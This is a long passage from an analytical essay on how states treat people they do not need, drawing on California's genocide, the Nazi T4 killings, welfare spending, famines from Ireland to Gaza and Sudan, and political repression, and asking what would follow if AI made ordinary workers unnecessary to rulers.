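Settlers can eliminate a people without killing them, by deporting them, breaking up their common land into private plots, or taking their children and raising them as whites. Wolfe therefore distinguished elimination from genocide, though he thought one could turn into the other.

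Within a few years, California moved from exploiting Native people towards eliminating them. Before the gold rush, its ranchers relied on Native cowhands and farm workers. Between 1848 and 1852 the non-Native population grew from roughly 14,000 to more than 200,000, and the newcomers wanted the rivers and valleys and could mine the gold themselves. In January 1851 Peter Burnett, the state's first governor, told the legislature to expect a war of extermination "until the Indian race becomes extinct". The state spent about $1.5 million on militia campaigns, and Congress repaid most of it. Federal negotiators signed 18 treaties that would have reserved land for the tribes, but the Senate rejected them all.

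California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. The historian Benjamin Madley documented roughly 9,500 to 16,000 killings, so disease, hunger and displacement must account for most of the fall. Mining silt ruined the salmon streams, and cattle ate the plants people had gathered. Many starved because the settlers didn't care what happened to them, while the militia hunted others down.

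Settlers in California never entirely stopped using Native labour. A state law of 1850 let them take Native children as unpaid workers, and kidnappers murdered parents to get children to sell. California is therefore a better example of people becoming replaceable than of people becoming useless, since a rancher who lost his Native workers could now hire from the many failed miners.

The California case is also evidence against relying on elections to protect people the state doesn't need. California had an elected government, and its voters wanted the militia campaigns against Native people, who couldn't vote or testify in court against whites.

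### Aktion T4

In autumn 1939 Hitler secretly authorised his staff to kill patients in German asylums, in a programme historians call Aktion T4. The victims belonged to German society, and many had relatives in the army, so the regime couldn't treat them as a foreign enemy.

The planners began with a quota. The historian Yehuda Bauer describes it in a volume edited by Bailer and Wetzel (2019), *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust*. Of every 1,000 Germans, the planners reckoned, ten needed psychiatric treatment, five needed a hospital bed and one should die, which gave a target of up to 70,000. (Bauer writes 10,000 instead of 1,000, but that must be a slip, since it would give a tenth as many deaths.)

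Asylums then filled in more than 200,000 forms, one for each patient. According to T4-Denkmal's *The registration form procedure*, three doctors read a copy of each form without seeing the patient. They marked it with a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival, and a senior doctor settled any disagreement.

A patient's work mattered a great deal to whether they survived. Asylums had long used patients in their workshops and fields to keep costs down. Holocaust Centre North's *The Ability to Work* describes a study that compared victims and survivors from the asylum at Uchtspringe. Among the victims, 54% did no work, half of that group because they were children. Every adult survivor worked. Doctors had classed 70% of the victims as unable to learn, compared with 5% of the survivors.

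Whether a patient's illness was hereditary made no practical difference, according to T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, even though the planners presented the programme as protecting German blood. Doctors also picked patients who were bedridden, noisy or difficult. Such patients cost more to look after, so nursing costs may explain some of the apparent effect of work.

After the war, American soldiers found the programme's accounts at Hartheim castle, one of the six gassing sites. According to the Comune di Modena's exhibition panel *Eutanasia selvaggia e Aktion 14 F 13*, the accountants recorded savings of 4,781,339.72 kg of bread and 885 million marks. The panel describes the money as a yearly saving, but that would be about 12,600 marks per victim a year. The figure is more plausible as a ten-year total, which would be roughly 3.50 marks per victim a day.

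That comes to less than 90 million marks a year, when Germany was spending tens of billions on the war. The saving was far too small to explain the mass murder. Other governments also had asylums, and most could have calculated what they would save by killing the patients.

In 1920 the law professor Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued for killing people they called "unworthy of life". In 1929 Hitler told a party rally that killing several hundred thousand of the weakest would strengthen the German race. Yet Bauer finds that most surviving documents from the 1930s and 1940s discuss money rather than heredity. These ideas seem to have persuaded doctors that killing patients was acceptable, while cost and convenience guided their choice of victims.

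Occupied France offers a rough comparison. Around 45,000 asylum patients died there of hunger and its effects, although nobody had ordered them killed. Official rations were too small to live on, and people locked in an asylum couldn't buy extra food on the black market. Deaths fell after the French government granted asylums more food in December 1942. Patients were equally useless to the French and German governments, but German officials set out to kill them, while French officials let them starve and later partly corrected the shortage.

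### The bishop's sermon

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings in a sermon (Galen 1941, *Sermon Delivered by Bishop Clemens August Count of Galen*). He described a 55-year-old farmer whose son had visited him in the asylum while on leave from the front. The authorities had since taken the farmer away as "unproductive". Galen said the state was treating patients like an old cow that no longer gave milk. He warned that if it could kill people for being unproductive, it could kill wounded soldiers, and nobody's life was safe.

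GHDI's *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, part of an online archive of German documents, includes secret letters that officials wrote about the sermon. One official feared that families with men at the front would believe the claim about wounded soldiers. Another, Tiessler, wanted to hang the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, worried that if they did, the regime would lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war, so he preferred to take revenge later.

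This is unusually direct evidence that a ruler's need for some people can protect others. The patients couldn't threaten anybody, but the regime needed the sons and neighbours of people like them to keep fighting. It also shows that such protection can be temporary, since Goebbels was postponing the quarrel until the regime no longer needed to avoid it. Viktor Brack, one of the programme's organisers, testified that its leaders kept the staff together to start a new round of killing after the war.

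Hitler stopped the gassing on 24 August, probably in part because of the sermon. Bauer also mentions the first setbacks in Russia and the need to free hospital beds for victims of British bombing. By T4's own count, its staff had already gassed 70,273 people, slightly more than the original target, so the planners lost little by stopping.

The killing continued, but less visibly. Asylums starved patients or gave them overdoses. In October 1941 Herbert Linden, the official in charge of asylums, was pleased to note that patients who didn't work were getting much less food than those who did. At the Eichberg asylum, which held about 1,500 people, 737 died in 1942 and 753 in 1943. Before the war, about 4% of German asylum patients died each year, according to the Modena panel.

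The range of victims also widened, as Galen had warned it would. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*, it came to include old people, victims of bombing and foreign forced labourers. T4-Denkmal's *Groups of victims* explains that the labourers had become too ill or exhausted to work.

Bauer puts the total at around 100,000, while the museum puts it at 250,000 and the historian Paul Weindling gives a similar number. Bauer's total includes only 30,000 deaths after August 1941, which looks too low because more than 2,000 patients died at one asylum from 1942 onwards. For children, the museum estimates at least 10,000 deaths, and *The First Into The Dark* (Robertson, Ley and Light, 2019) gives more than 5,000.

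In occupied Poland, the SS was less interested in heredity or the cost of food. By autumn 1941 it had murdered about 30,000 patients there and in neighbouring German provinces to make room for ethnic German settlers. The army and the SS turned the emptied hospitals into barracks and storehouses. As in California, the killers wanted the place where people lived and had no use for the people.

### Paying for people who don't work

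Today's welfare states spend heavily on retired people, which is evidence against the idea that governments abandon people they do not need. Public pensions cost about 8% of national income in the average OECD country and about 16% in Italy, which spends roughly four times as much on pensions as on education. The United States paid about $1.5 trillion in Social Security benefits in 2024.

People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test than children, because a government that pays for schools is also training its future workers and taxpayers. Sweden pays for personal assistants for about 13,000 such people, who each get around 130 hours of help a week on average. This costs more than $200,000 per person each year, and most of them will pay back very little of it in taxes.

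But rich democracies haven't always been kind to people like these. In the 1960s the Willowbrook institution in New York packed thousands of disabled children and adults into filthy, understaffed wards. Conditions changed only after a television reporter got inside in 1972 and parents sued the state. Until Congress passed a law in 1975, American public schools shut out around a million disabled children altogether. These governments neglected people without meaning to hurt them, and stopped only when somebody with more influence made them.

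### Why do governments pay?

Politicians are afraid to cut pensions partly because pensioners vote more than the young do. In American presidential elections, about three-quarters of people over 65 turn out, compared with about half of those under 25.

It doesn't explain why states without free elections also pay pensions. Bismarck introduced them in Germany in 1889 to draw workers away from the socialists, even though parliament couldn't dismiss his government. China now pays retired city employees more than 3,000 yuan a month on average, but retired villagers only about 200. The gap partly reflects what people paid in, but it is also what one would expect from a government that worries more about unrest in cities than in villages.

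Votes explain even less about people with severe intellectual disabilities, many of whom can't vote and some of whom aren't legally allowed to.

Disabled people have relatives who can vote, work and make trouble. Parents won the American court cases over disabled children's schooling, and relatives mattered even under the Nazis. Bauer knows of no case in which the T4 staff killed a patient whose close family had explicitly demanded otherwise, and says that after 1941 they concentrated on children, especially those of single mothers. His first claim may be too strong, since many families learned of a transfer only when the ashes arrived. But most of the German Jews who lived openly in Germany until 1945 were married to non-Jews, which suggests that relatives could sometimes protect even the people the regime most wanted to destroy.

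Voters could also support people the state doesn't need out of self-interest, even if none of them are relatives. Most voters expect to grow old, so a pension is a kind of insurance for them. Galen used the same reasoning when he told his listeners that they might be next. Self-interest would explain why governments are more generous to the old than to prisoners, since few voters expect to go to prison. It explains support for people born with severe disabilities less well, because a taxpayer can't become one of them, though he could have a disabled child or a bad accident.

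Perhaps many people don't want others to suffer, but foreign aid suggests that this concern is weak when the others are strangers. Aid is a rough measure of it because poor foreigners don't vote in the donor's elections and mostly have no relatives there. In 2024 the rich donor countries gave about $212 billion, or 0.33% of their income, while they spend around 20% on pensions, health care and other social support at home. Even 0.33% may overstate their generosity, because some aid also buys influence.

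### Do people have to pay taxes to matter?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of their case but doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters that much. He points to Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president in 2012, who told donors that 47% of Americans paid no income tax and would vote for his opponent regardless. Romney lost the election, and the people he described kept their right to vote.

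The example is imperfect because many of the 47% were low-paid workers who paid payroll and sales taxes, and others were pensioners who had paid income tax for decades. But it shows that a government can go on representing people who contribute little to its revenue.

Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring. He too thinks that ordinary people's limited influence comes from their leverage, and he expects them to lose that leverage once the system no longer needs their work.

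Defenders of the original argument can add that people who pay no tax live among people the state needs. A pensioner's daughter may be a nurse, and a disabled child's father may drive a lorry. A government that stopped caring for dependants would anger workers it relies on, so its good treatment of dependants today doesn't show how it would treat people if everyone were a dependant.

This reply is convincing, and the Nazi letters support it, but it is incomplete. A nurse's usefulness gives her bargaining power, but it doesn't explain why she would use that power to help others. She could use it just to get higher pay for herself. If she uses it to protect her mother, she must care about her mother, and if she votes for better care of disabled strangers, she must either care about them or fear becoming disabled.

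### If nobody were needed

If AI replaced most workers, having a working relative would protect far fewer people. A ruler's few remaining insiders could still keep their relatives safe, because an engineer who can retrain the army's AI can insist on good treatment for his mother. If a ruler depended on 5,000 such insiders and each protected 50 relatives and friends, they would protect at most 250,000 people, or 0.5% of a country of 50 million.

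The fear of growing old would protect the public only if the people who felt it still made the decisions, and a dictator with private doctors has no reason to worry about relying on the state pension.

Voting is a harder case, because legal rights can outlast the conditions that produced them. Courts and police protect the property of a woman who inherited a fortune, even though nobody needs her work. Citizens might keep their votes and pensions after their work was no longer needed. That would depend on whether the people or machines that enforced the law kept enforcing it against a ruler who wanted to break it. In a democracy that kept control of its machines, the voters, nearly all of whom would not work, would decide whether to look after people who don't work.

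Sympathy is the only one of these motives that never depended on need or power, and a rich ruler with very little of it could still afford to help people. The aid donors gave in 2024 would come to about $265 each if split equally among the world's poorest 800 million or so people. If the donors' economies were ten times as large and they gave the same 0.33%, each person would get about $2,650, enough to lift all of them out of extreme poverty. But donors can withdraw aid whenever they like, and many cut it in 2025.

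A record of kindness does not guarantee future kindness. The German psychiatrist Paul Nitsche pioneered gentler treatment of mental patients, but in 1941 he became the chief physician of T4, the Nazi program that killed people with mental illnesses and disabilities.

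## What famines show about neglect and accountability

Famine can be a clear case of neglect, because a government can let people starve without ordering anyone to hurt them. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) cites an estimate that 70 to 80 million people died in famines in the twentieth century. But in the two worst famines discussed below, the government went beyond neglect by taking people's food, and in one of them it also stopped people from leaving to look for more.

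A famine is sudden starvation that raises the death rate in part of a country. It differs from the permanent hunger of very poor people, which kills more slowly and gets less attention.

### Sen's claim about democracy

The economist Amartya Sen was nine when starving villagers began walking past his school in Bengal in 1943. He later argued that governments can prevent famines quite easily and that democracies do so. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

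In Sen's claim, "substantial" excludes small famines, "independent" excludes colonies, and "relatively free press" excludes countries that hold elections but jail editors. These qualifications make the claim easier to defend, perhaps too easy. No evidence could count against it if his supporters responded to every famine in a democracy by saying the country wasn't really democratic.

Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent because people often starve in places that have food. A drought leaves a farm labourer with no harvest work and no wages, so he can't buy the rice that is still on sale in the market. If the government pays him to dig a canal, he can buy the rice, and traders have a reason to bring more.

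Elections give governments a reason to prevent famine. In a lecture that The New York Review of Books printed in 1990, Sen said that with elections, opposition parties and a free press, "no government can escape severe penalty" for letting a famine happen. The press also keeps the government informed. Local officials who fear blame hide bad news from their superiors, but reporters who don't work for those officials can publish it.

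Neither mechanism requires the government to need the victims. A landless labourer in a drought produces nothing and pays hardly any tax, but he can still vote, and a newspaper can still print his photograph. If Sen is right, accountability (the ability of subjects to punish a ruler for failures) can protect people who have no economic value to the state.

His main evidence comes from India and China. British officials in India drew up Famine Codes in 1880, which set out when to open relief works and what to pay. They often applied the codes late, and in Bengal in 1943 they didn't apply them at all. After independence in 1947, Indian governments used much the same methods fairly promptly, and Sen counts no famine since. The methods had existed for decades, so something must have changed in the willingness to use them. (Independent India also had no world war to fight, and could get American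 grain.)

China was better than India at distributing food and providing health care, yet it had the largest famine on record. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and merge farms into huge communes. Local officials competed to report imaginary harvests, and in 1959 and 1960 the national leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. In 1959 China exported 4.2 million tonnes more grain than it imported, enough to feed about 23 million people for a year at half a kilogram a day each. No newspaper could report the famine, and the policies continued for three years.

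Mao later came close to conceding Sen's point about information. "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below", he said in 1962, as quoted by Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*. (He did not mean elections.)

India did much worse than China at preventing deaths outside famines. In 1986 its death rate was 12 per 1,000 people, compared with 7 in China. In a population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. About every eight years, ordinary poverty and disease therefore caused as many extra deaths in India as China's famine had caused in total, even on a high estimate of 29.5 million. The death of a slightly underfed child from diarrhoea isn't news the way a starving village is, and India's voters and newspapers let that kind of neglect continue for decades.

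### Democracies where people starved

Bihar, a poor Indian state of about 50 million people, is the most awkward case for Sen's argument to explain. After the rains failed in 1966, a survey of the worst-hit areas found people eating about 1,450 calories a day. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen's figures, farmers there ate 1,840 and labourers only 1,210. Registered deaths in 1967 were 34% higher than in 1968.

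Plümper and Neumayer estimate excess deaths in Bihar at 1 per 1,000 people in 1966 and 3.5 per 1,000 in 1967, which would be about 50,000 and 175,000 deaths. Deaths were poorly registered, so the true figures could be quite different. Even so, Bihar lost under 0.5% of its people on these numbers, compared with between 2.5% and 4.5% in China.

Electoral politics delayed the response in Bihar. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election because that would have meant admitting failure. The central government, which considered the state's leaders incompetent, was also slow to help, although the same party ran both governments. The state government lost the election anyway, and its successor declared a famine in April 1967. Bihar eventually received 2.5 million tonnes of grain, about half of what it had asked for, mostly from the United States rather than other parts of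 India. Voters did punish the state government, as Sen predicts, but only after people had begun to die.

Malawi's famine of 2002 is a different kind of exception. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, points out that the country had a free press, competing parties and a government that took food supplies seriously. He blames the weak government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on. Estimates of the death toll range from under a thousand to tens of thousands. When food ran short in Niger in 2005, the elected president denied that there was a famine.

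Rubin later compared Malawi and Niger with Bihar, looked for a general pattern across countries, and questioned whether democracy protects people as strongly as Sen's readers tend to assume. His cases disprove the claim that democracies never have famines, unless "substantial" is defined to cover only very large ones, but they don't show that people would have been safer under a dictator. A government that can't afford grain is also a poor test of neglect, because neglect requires the ability to help.

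### When ignoring a famine wins support

Plümper and Neumayer explain the exceptions by the political support a government can lose when it provides relief. If it buys grain in districts with a good harvest, food prices rise there. If it opens the country to cheap imports, farmers lose money, and if it pays for public works, somebody has to pay more tax. A government that cares only about support will therefore let people starve when helping them would lose it more support than ignoring them.

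Suppose a drought hits 5% of voters. If the government ignored the drought, it would lose those votes and another 3% from people who are appalled. Relief would raise food prices and lose the government 10%, so it would lose fewer votes by doing nothing. Relief would be the better choice if the drought hit 20% of voters. A democratic government may therefore be less likely to relieve a famine in a small, unpopular district than one that affects a quarter of the country.

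An autocrat makes the same comparison but counts fewer people. He can compensate a few landowners in his winning coalition for their lost crops and leave their labourers with nothing.

Free grain from abroad lets a government feed the hungry without taking anything from anyone else, which should help under either system. But an autocrat can divert the grain to his soldiers and officials, so less of it reaches the starving.

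Plümper and Neumayer tested this on 130 poorer countries between 1972 and 2000. Famine killed an average of 43,000 people in the nine cases in democracies and 82,000 in the 26 cases in autocracies. Food aid saved lives under both systems when a large share of the population needed help, but its estimated effect was about four times as strong in democracies.

The averages depend on very few famines. Sudan's 1988 famine, with 250,000 deaths, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the deaths in democracies, and Bangladesh's 1974 famine accounts for about 70% of those in autocracies. Twenty-three of the 35 cases killed fewer than 1,000 people. North Korea is excluded for lack of data, and including it would probably have made autocracies look worse.

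### Free speech and the people it leaves out

Alex de Waal, a famine researcher at Tufts University, tested the part of Sen's argument about information in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*. He plotted famines since 1900 against each country's score for freedom of expression, which runs from 0 to 1. Very few famines struck countries that scored above their region's average. In the group of countries most often used to test Sen's claim, every famine in a country scoring 0.5 or higher killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan.

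De Waal concludes that most famines "strike in the dark". He also finds that almost everywhere experts try to measure hunger, the authorities obstruct them or manipulate the figures. Rulers probably wouldn't do this if publicity made no difference to them. But wars cause both censorship and hunger, so we can't tell from his graphs how many famines a freer press would have prevented.

Most of the exceptions fall into two groups. Some are states too weak to help anyone, such as Somalia. In the others, the government was targeting the minority that went hungry, as in Tigray in Ethiopia. Southern Sudan belongs to the second group. Between 1986 and 1989 Sudan had competitive elections and a free press, but the government was fighting a rebellion in the south. Southerners had few seats in the assembly, and northern newspapers paid them little attention.

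Elsewhere in Africa in the 1980s, Sen's theory was better at predicting who would starve than at explaining why. Botswana avoided famine and held free elections, but one party won them all and used drought relief to keep the loyalty of rural voters. Zimbabwe's government fed most of its people through the droughts but withheld food from Matabeleland, where it was hunting dissidents. Kenya had only one legal party but avoided famine in 1984 because President Moi understood that his survival depended on feeding the central highlands and the cities. Ethiopia's military dictatorship published clear warnings of the famine that began in 1983, but foreign governments largely ignored them.

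In Botswana and Kenya, rulers fed people whose anger could have driven them from power. Elections are the most reliable way to make rulers fear losing power, but riots can do it too. A ruler who fears only riots, however, can stop feeding people once he has enough police.

### How to classify a famine

"Neglect" is too kind a word for some famines and too harsh for others. Marcus (2003), in *Famine Crimes in International Law*, distinguishes four degrees of government conduct:

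1. **Incompetence:** the government would like to help but can't.
2. **Indifference:** it could probably help but doesn't care to.
3. **Recklessness:** its own policies cause the famine, and it continues them after learning that people are starving.
4. **Intent:** it uses hunger to destroy a troublesome population.

Marcus numbers the degrees in the opposite order, with intent as the first. He would prosecute officials only if they acted recklessly or intentionally. His scheme has been more popular among political scientists than among lawyers, according to *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025).

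These degrees describe what rulers were thinking, which historians may never establish. It's easier to begin with four questions about what happened:

- Did the ruler know that people were starving? A ruler who punished everyone who brought bad news can't plead ignorance.
- Was there food in the country, or money to import some?
- Did the government take food from the people who starved?
- Did it block relief, or stop people from leaving to look for food?

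A famine was a case of neglect if the ruler knew about it and had food but did nothing. If the government took the food, the famine was a case of extraction, the state's seizure of labour, food or money by force. Blocking relief is strong evidence of deliberate starvation, though a government may have another reason for it, such as fear of foreign spies. A government that had neither food nor money was unable to help.

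The table applies these questions to five famines. The ranges for deaths are wide because hardly anyone counted the dead at the time.

| Famine | Deaths (millions) | Did the ruler know? | Was there food? | Did the state take food? | Did it block relief? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1845–52 | 1–1.5 | Yes | Yes, or money to buy it | No, but landlords took rent | No, but it set harsh conditions | Neglect |
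| Bengal, 1943–44 | 0.8–3.8 | Yes | Disputed for Bengal; available elsewhere | Some | It restricted imports | Neglect |
| Ukraine, 1932–33 | 3.5–5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extraction, then deliberate starvation |
| China, 1959–61 | 15–45 | Partly at first | Too little, but some went abroad | Yes | In some places | Extraction |
| North Korea, 1990s | 0.6–3.5 | Yes | Too little, but aid was on offer | Some | In part | Neglect, with some blocked relief |

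### Ireland and Bengal

The British government in London knew that disease was destroying Ireland's potatoes. Irish newspapers described the hunger, and Ireland elected 105 members of parliament, though hardly any of the starving could vote. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, so the state was able to help.

The British government then closed the soup kitchens and made Irish ratepayers pay most of the cost of relief. A new rule denied help to any family that held more than a quarter of an acre unless it gave up the land. Many ministers thought free food would make the Irish lazy. The Treasury spent about £8 million on the famine, although in the 1830s it had paid slave owners £20 million in compensation.

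Neglect was not the only cause of the famine. Tenants sold oats and pigs to pay their rent while they went hungry, and landlords who wanted to graze cattle evicted hundreds of thousands of people. But the government didn't send soldiers to search cabins for food, and its main failure was to end relief that worked.

Officials in Bengal also knew of the famine. The governor, Thomas Rutherford, told the viceroy that he hadn't declared a famine because the Famine Codes would have obliged him to provide relief. Sen thinks that Bengal had nearly as much food as usual, and that wartime inflation raised its price beyond what farm labourers could afford. Other economists think the harvest was worse than he believes.

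The government also made the shortage worse. In 1942 it removed rice and boats from coastal districts so that an invading Japanese army couldn't use them. Winston Churchill's war cabinet later limited grain shipments to India, saying it had too few ships.

The Bengal famine shows how a ruler's needs can determine who eats. Officials and employers gave soldiers, civil servants and workers in war industries priority for food so that they would not leave their jobs. Landless labourers, who were not essential to the war effort, died in the largest numbers. Sen recalls that the people he knew at school showed no sign of distress.

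On 22 August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of people dying in the streets. The pictures made headlines abroad, and in October the army took over relief. So publicity helped people who couldn't vote out the government, but it came late. More than half of the deaths happened in 1944, mostly from diseases such as malaria, after there was enough food again.

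### Ukraine and China

Stalin's government wanted grain to feed its growing cities and to sell abroad for machinery. It set quotas that Ukrainian villages couldn't meet, sent brigades to search houses for hidden food, and banned deliveries of manufactured goods to villages that fell behind. It kept exporting grain while people starved. In January 1933 it forbade peasants to leave Ukraine in search of food, which is hard to explain as a way of collecting grain.

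Marcus writes that at least five million people died in Ukraine, but many demographers now estimate about four million. He also writes that hunger was largely unknown across the border in Russia, but people starved in large numbers along the Volga too, and more than a million died in Kazakhstan. Food seizures killed people across much of the Soviet Union, and Stalin added measures aimed at Ukraine. Historians still disagree about whether he meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation.

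In the spring of 1933 the Soviet state sent some of the grain back, much of it for seed and for people working in the fields. It needed a harvest that year, so someone who could plough had a better chance of eating than someone too weak to work. The state's need for the peasants' labour, which had led it to take their food, also led it to return a little.

China's government took a larger share of the grain harvest as the harvest shrank. Grain output averaged 308 kg per person in 1956 and 1957 and fell by 17% in 1959. Over the same period, the state's net share rose from about 17% to 28%. Together, these changes cut the grain left in the countryside from about 256 kg to 184 kg per head of the whole population. If the state had kept its share at 17%, 212 kg would have been left. On this rough calculation, about two-fifths of the loss came from the state's larger share and the rest from the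 poor harvest, which the Great Leap Forward had largely caused.

The false harvest reports explain only part of this. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against anyone who agreed with Peng, and few officials then dared to report hunger. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, local officials blocked the roads and intercepted letters asking for help. Marcus's term "recklessness" fits Mao well, because he had caused much of his own ignorance.

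### North Korea

North Korea had a real food shortage, because it had lost cheap fuel and fertiliser from the Soviet Union and floods ruined crops in 1995. But the government was slow to ask for help and then obstructed the organisations that brought it. According to Plümper and Neumayer, aid went to officials and soldiers, while whole regions that the regime considered unimportant for its survival got none. As foreign grain arrived, the government also cut its own food purchases.

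This is close to what selectorate theory predicts for a ruler with a tiny winning coalition. The regime had no evident reason to want people in the north-eastern industrial towns dead. But when food ran short, it put them last, because their work was worth little once their factories had stopped for lack of fuel, and they couldn't threaten anyone in the capital.

Plümper and Neumayer cite one estimate that North Korea's famine killed 600,000 to a million people from 1995 to 2000, and others as high as 3.5 million. Marcus says that more than two million of the country's 22 million people had starved since 1994.

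### How many of the deaths came from neglect alone

Suppose every death in the Irish, Bengal and North Korean famines counts as neglect, and every death in the Ukrainian and Chinese famines as extraction or deliberate starvation. The first three famines killed between 2.4 and 8.8 million people, and the other two between 18.5 and 50 million. Extraction or deliberate starvation then accounts for between 68% and 95% of the deaths, depending on which estimates are right.

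China dominates this sum, and without it the share could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The sorting is also crude. Some people in China would have gone hungry even if the state had taken no more than usual, and some in North Korea died because soldiers seized food or officials blocked relief. Five famous famines are also not a representative sample.

Counting only famines also leaves out slower deaths, where neglect does much more harm. India's extra 3.9 million deaths a year occurred because governments hadn't provided things like clinics, clean water and schooling for girls, not because of requisitions or sieges.

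### Starvation as a weapon

De Waal insists that "starve" is a transitive verb, because starvation is something people do to one another. Armies have long besieged towns, but governments can also besiege whole regions by closing roads, burning crops and turning back relief trucks. Destroying hospitals and water pipes adds to the deaths, because most famine victims die of infections their weakened bodies can't fight.

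Ethiopia's government, which published warnings about the famine, did this in the 1980s. Hunger was worst in regions with rebel movements. Marcus quotes the foreign minister telling an American diplomat that "food is a major element in our strategy against the secessionists". The minister was describing instrumental repression, in which the government starved people because it feared the rebels living among them.

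Gaza is a recent example under a government that faces elections. For about eleven weeks from March 2025, Israel let no food or other supplies into the territory. Its leaders said they wanted to pressure Hamas. In August the IPC, a hunger-monitoring system run by UN agencies, governments and charities, confirmed famine in and around Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding, denied that it was starving civilians, and accused Hamas of stealing aid.

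In answer to the four questions, the Israeli government knew about the hunger, food was waiting at the border, and the government blocked relief during those weeks. Hunger eased after a ceasefire in October 2025, but *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) reports that 67% of people in Gaza still face crisis-level hunger or worse. Israel has competitive elections and a lively press, but people in Gaza can't vote in those elections, and Israel didn't let foreign reporters enter Gaza freely. De Waal counts Gaza among his cases of targeted minorities. The government's accountability to Israeli voters protected people in Gaza only as far as those voters cared about them.

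In Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces since 2023, nearly 19.5 million people, or 41% of the population, face crisis-level hunger or worse. According to Fahmy, the UN's food agencies expect 13 areas to remain at risk of famine through January 2027, and sorghum prices have more than doubled in a year.

Drought has hit roughly half of Sudan, according to a World Health Organization statement in allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026). But in allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026), the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese political coalition, blames the famine on the war, restrictions on aid and the destruction of people's livelihoods. The alliance has its own political interests, but the siege of El Fasher supports its view. The Rapid Support Forces surrounded the city for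 about 18 months before capturing it in October 2025, and hungry residents ate animal feed.

Both sides in Sudan earn money from gold and get weapons from abroad, so they lose little revenue when farmers are ruined. That may be one reason they let the hunger continue. It can't be the main reason for the sieges, which had a military purpose.

### A ruler with machines and plenty of food

Suppose a ruler has robots to grow the food, and nobody can vote him out, overthrow him or embarrass him. He would have little reason to seize peasants' grain, just as Leopold would have had little reason to set rubber quotas if machines had gathered the rubber.

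Relief would also become very cheap. Half a kilogram of grain a day comes to about 180 kg per person per year, which costs around $55 at $300 a tonne. Feeding ten million people for a year would cost about $550 million, plus transport. That's roughly 0.5% of the income of a ruler who takes in $100 billion a year, and he wouldn't have to raise taxes or food prices to pay for it.

Plümper and Neumayer compare what a ruler gains politically from famine relief with what he gives up to provide it. Both would shrink to almost nothing, so a mild preference would decide whether he helped, as in the mass-killing model once revolt is impossible. Some rulers would probably help, since China's Qing emperors ran large relief operations without facing elections. Food aid would also lose its influence, because a ruler who had plenty of grain but chose not to share it wouldn't need food from donors.

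Better information would prevent some famines. Satellites and AI could show a ruler which villages had lost their crops, even if every local official lied. Mao might have stopped exporting grain in 1959 if he had believed such a report. But Rutherford knew that Bengal was starving and chose not to declare a famine. And if only the ruler sees the surveillance data, the public cannot use it to protest.

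A ruler who no longer needed the people would find chronic deprivation easier to ignore than famine. Even in India, voters and newspapers put too little pressure on governments to end such deprivation, and this ruler would face no pressure at all.

Deliberate starvation depends more on what the ruler fears. A ruler with no rebels to defeat would have no military reason to besiege a town. But a ruler who still feared a rebellion could use drones to besiege a hostile province, and could starve it without losing any farmers he needed.

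Whatever the ruler's motive, people would have fewer ways to save themselves. In earlier famines, some people survived by hiding grain, eating wild plants or slipping past guards to reach a city. If machines farmed all the good land and watched all the roads, people would depend on the ruler's deliveries for every meal.

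## Sorting violence that serves power from cruelty that does not

Instrumental repression, the violence rulers use to keep power, loses its purpose when the threat to their power ends. If most state violence is of this kind, rulers would use far less of it once they had nothing to fear from their people, and AI could give them that security. The effect would depend on how much past violence was a response to real threats, and on what motivated the rest.

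### When people resist, governments repress

Political scientists define *repression* as a government's use or threat of force against people in its territory to deter or punish challenges to its rule. It ranges from spying and arrests to mass killing. *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007) reviewed 40 years of statistical research on repression. Every study that examined the effect of dissent found that governments repressed more when people protested, rioted or rebelled, regardless of country, period or method of measurement. Davenport named this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness" and called its consistency astonishing because few findings in political science survive close scrutiny.

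Repression has no reliable effect on dissent. Sometimes it reduces protest, sometimes it provokes more, and sometimes it makes no difference. Governments still rely heavily on it, a mismatch Davenport calls the "punishment puzzle".

Repression may continue partly because of inertia. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, which covers periods of repression between 1976 and 2006, describes repression as persistent and slow to adapt, and finds that it rarely changes unless something disturbs the people in power. A secret police force with a budget to protect has its own reasons to keep finding suspects. Violence that began as a response to a threat can therefore outlast the threat, and a ruler whom nobody can disturb might never stop it.

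It is also hard to learn from these studies what happens when nobody resists, because people in a quiet country may be contented or terrified. There was almost no open protest in the Soviet Union in 1937, but Stalin's secret police shot about 680,000 people in that year and the next. The problem is worse because human rights organisations record what governments do but not what their opponents do, so researchers have to count protests from newspaper reports, which miss the small ones.

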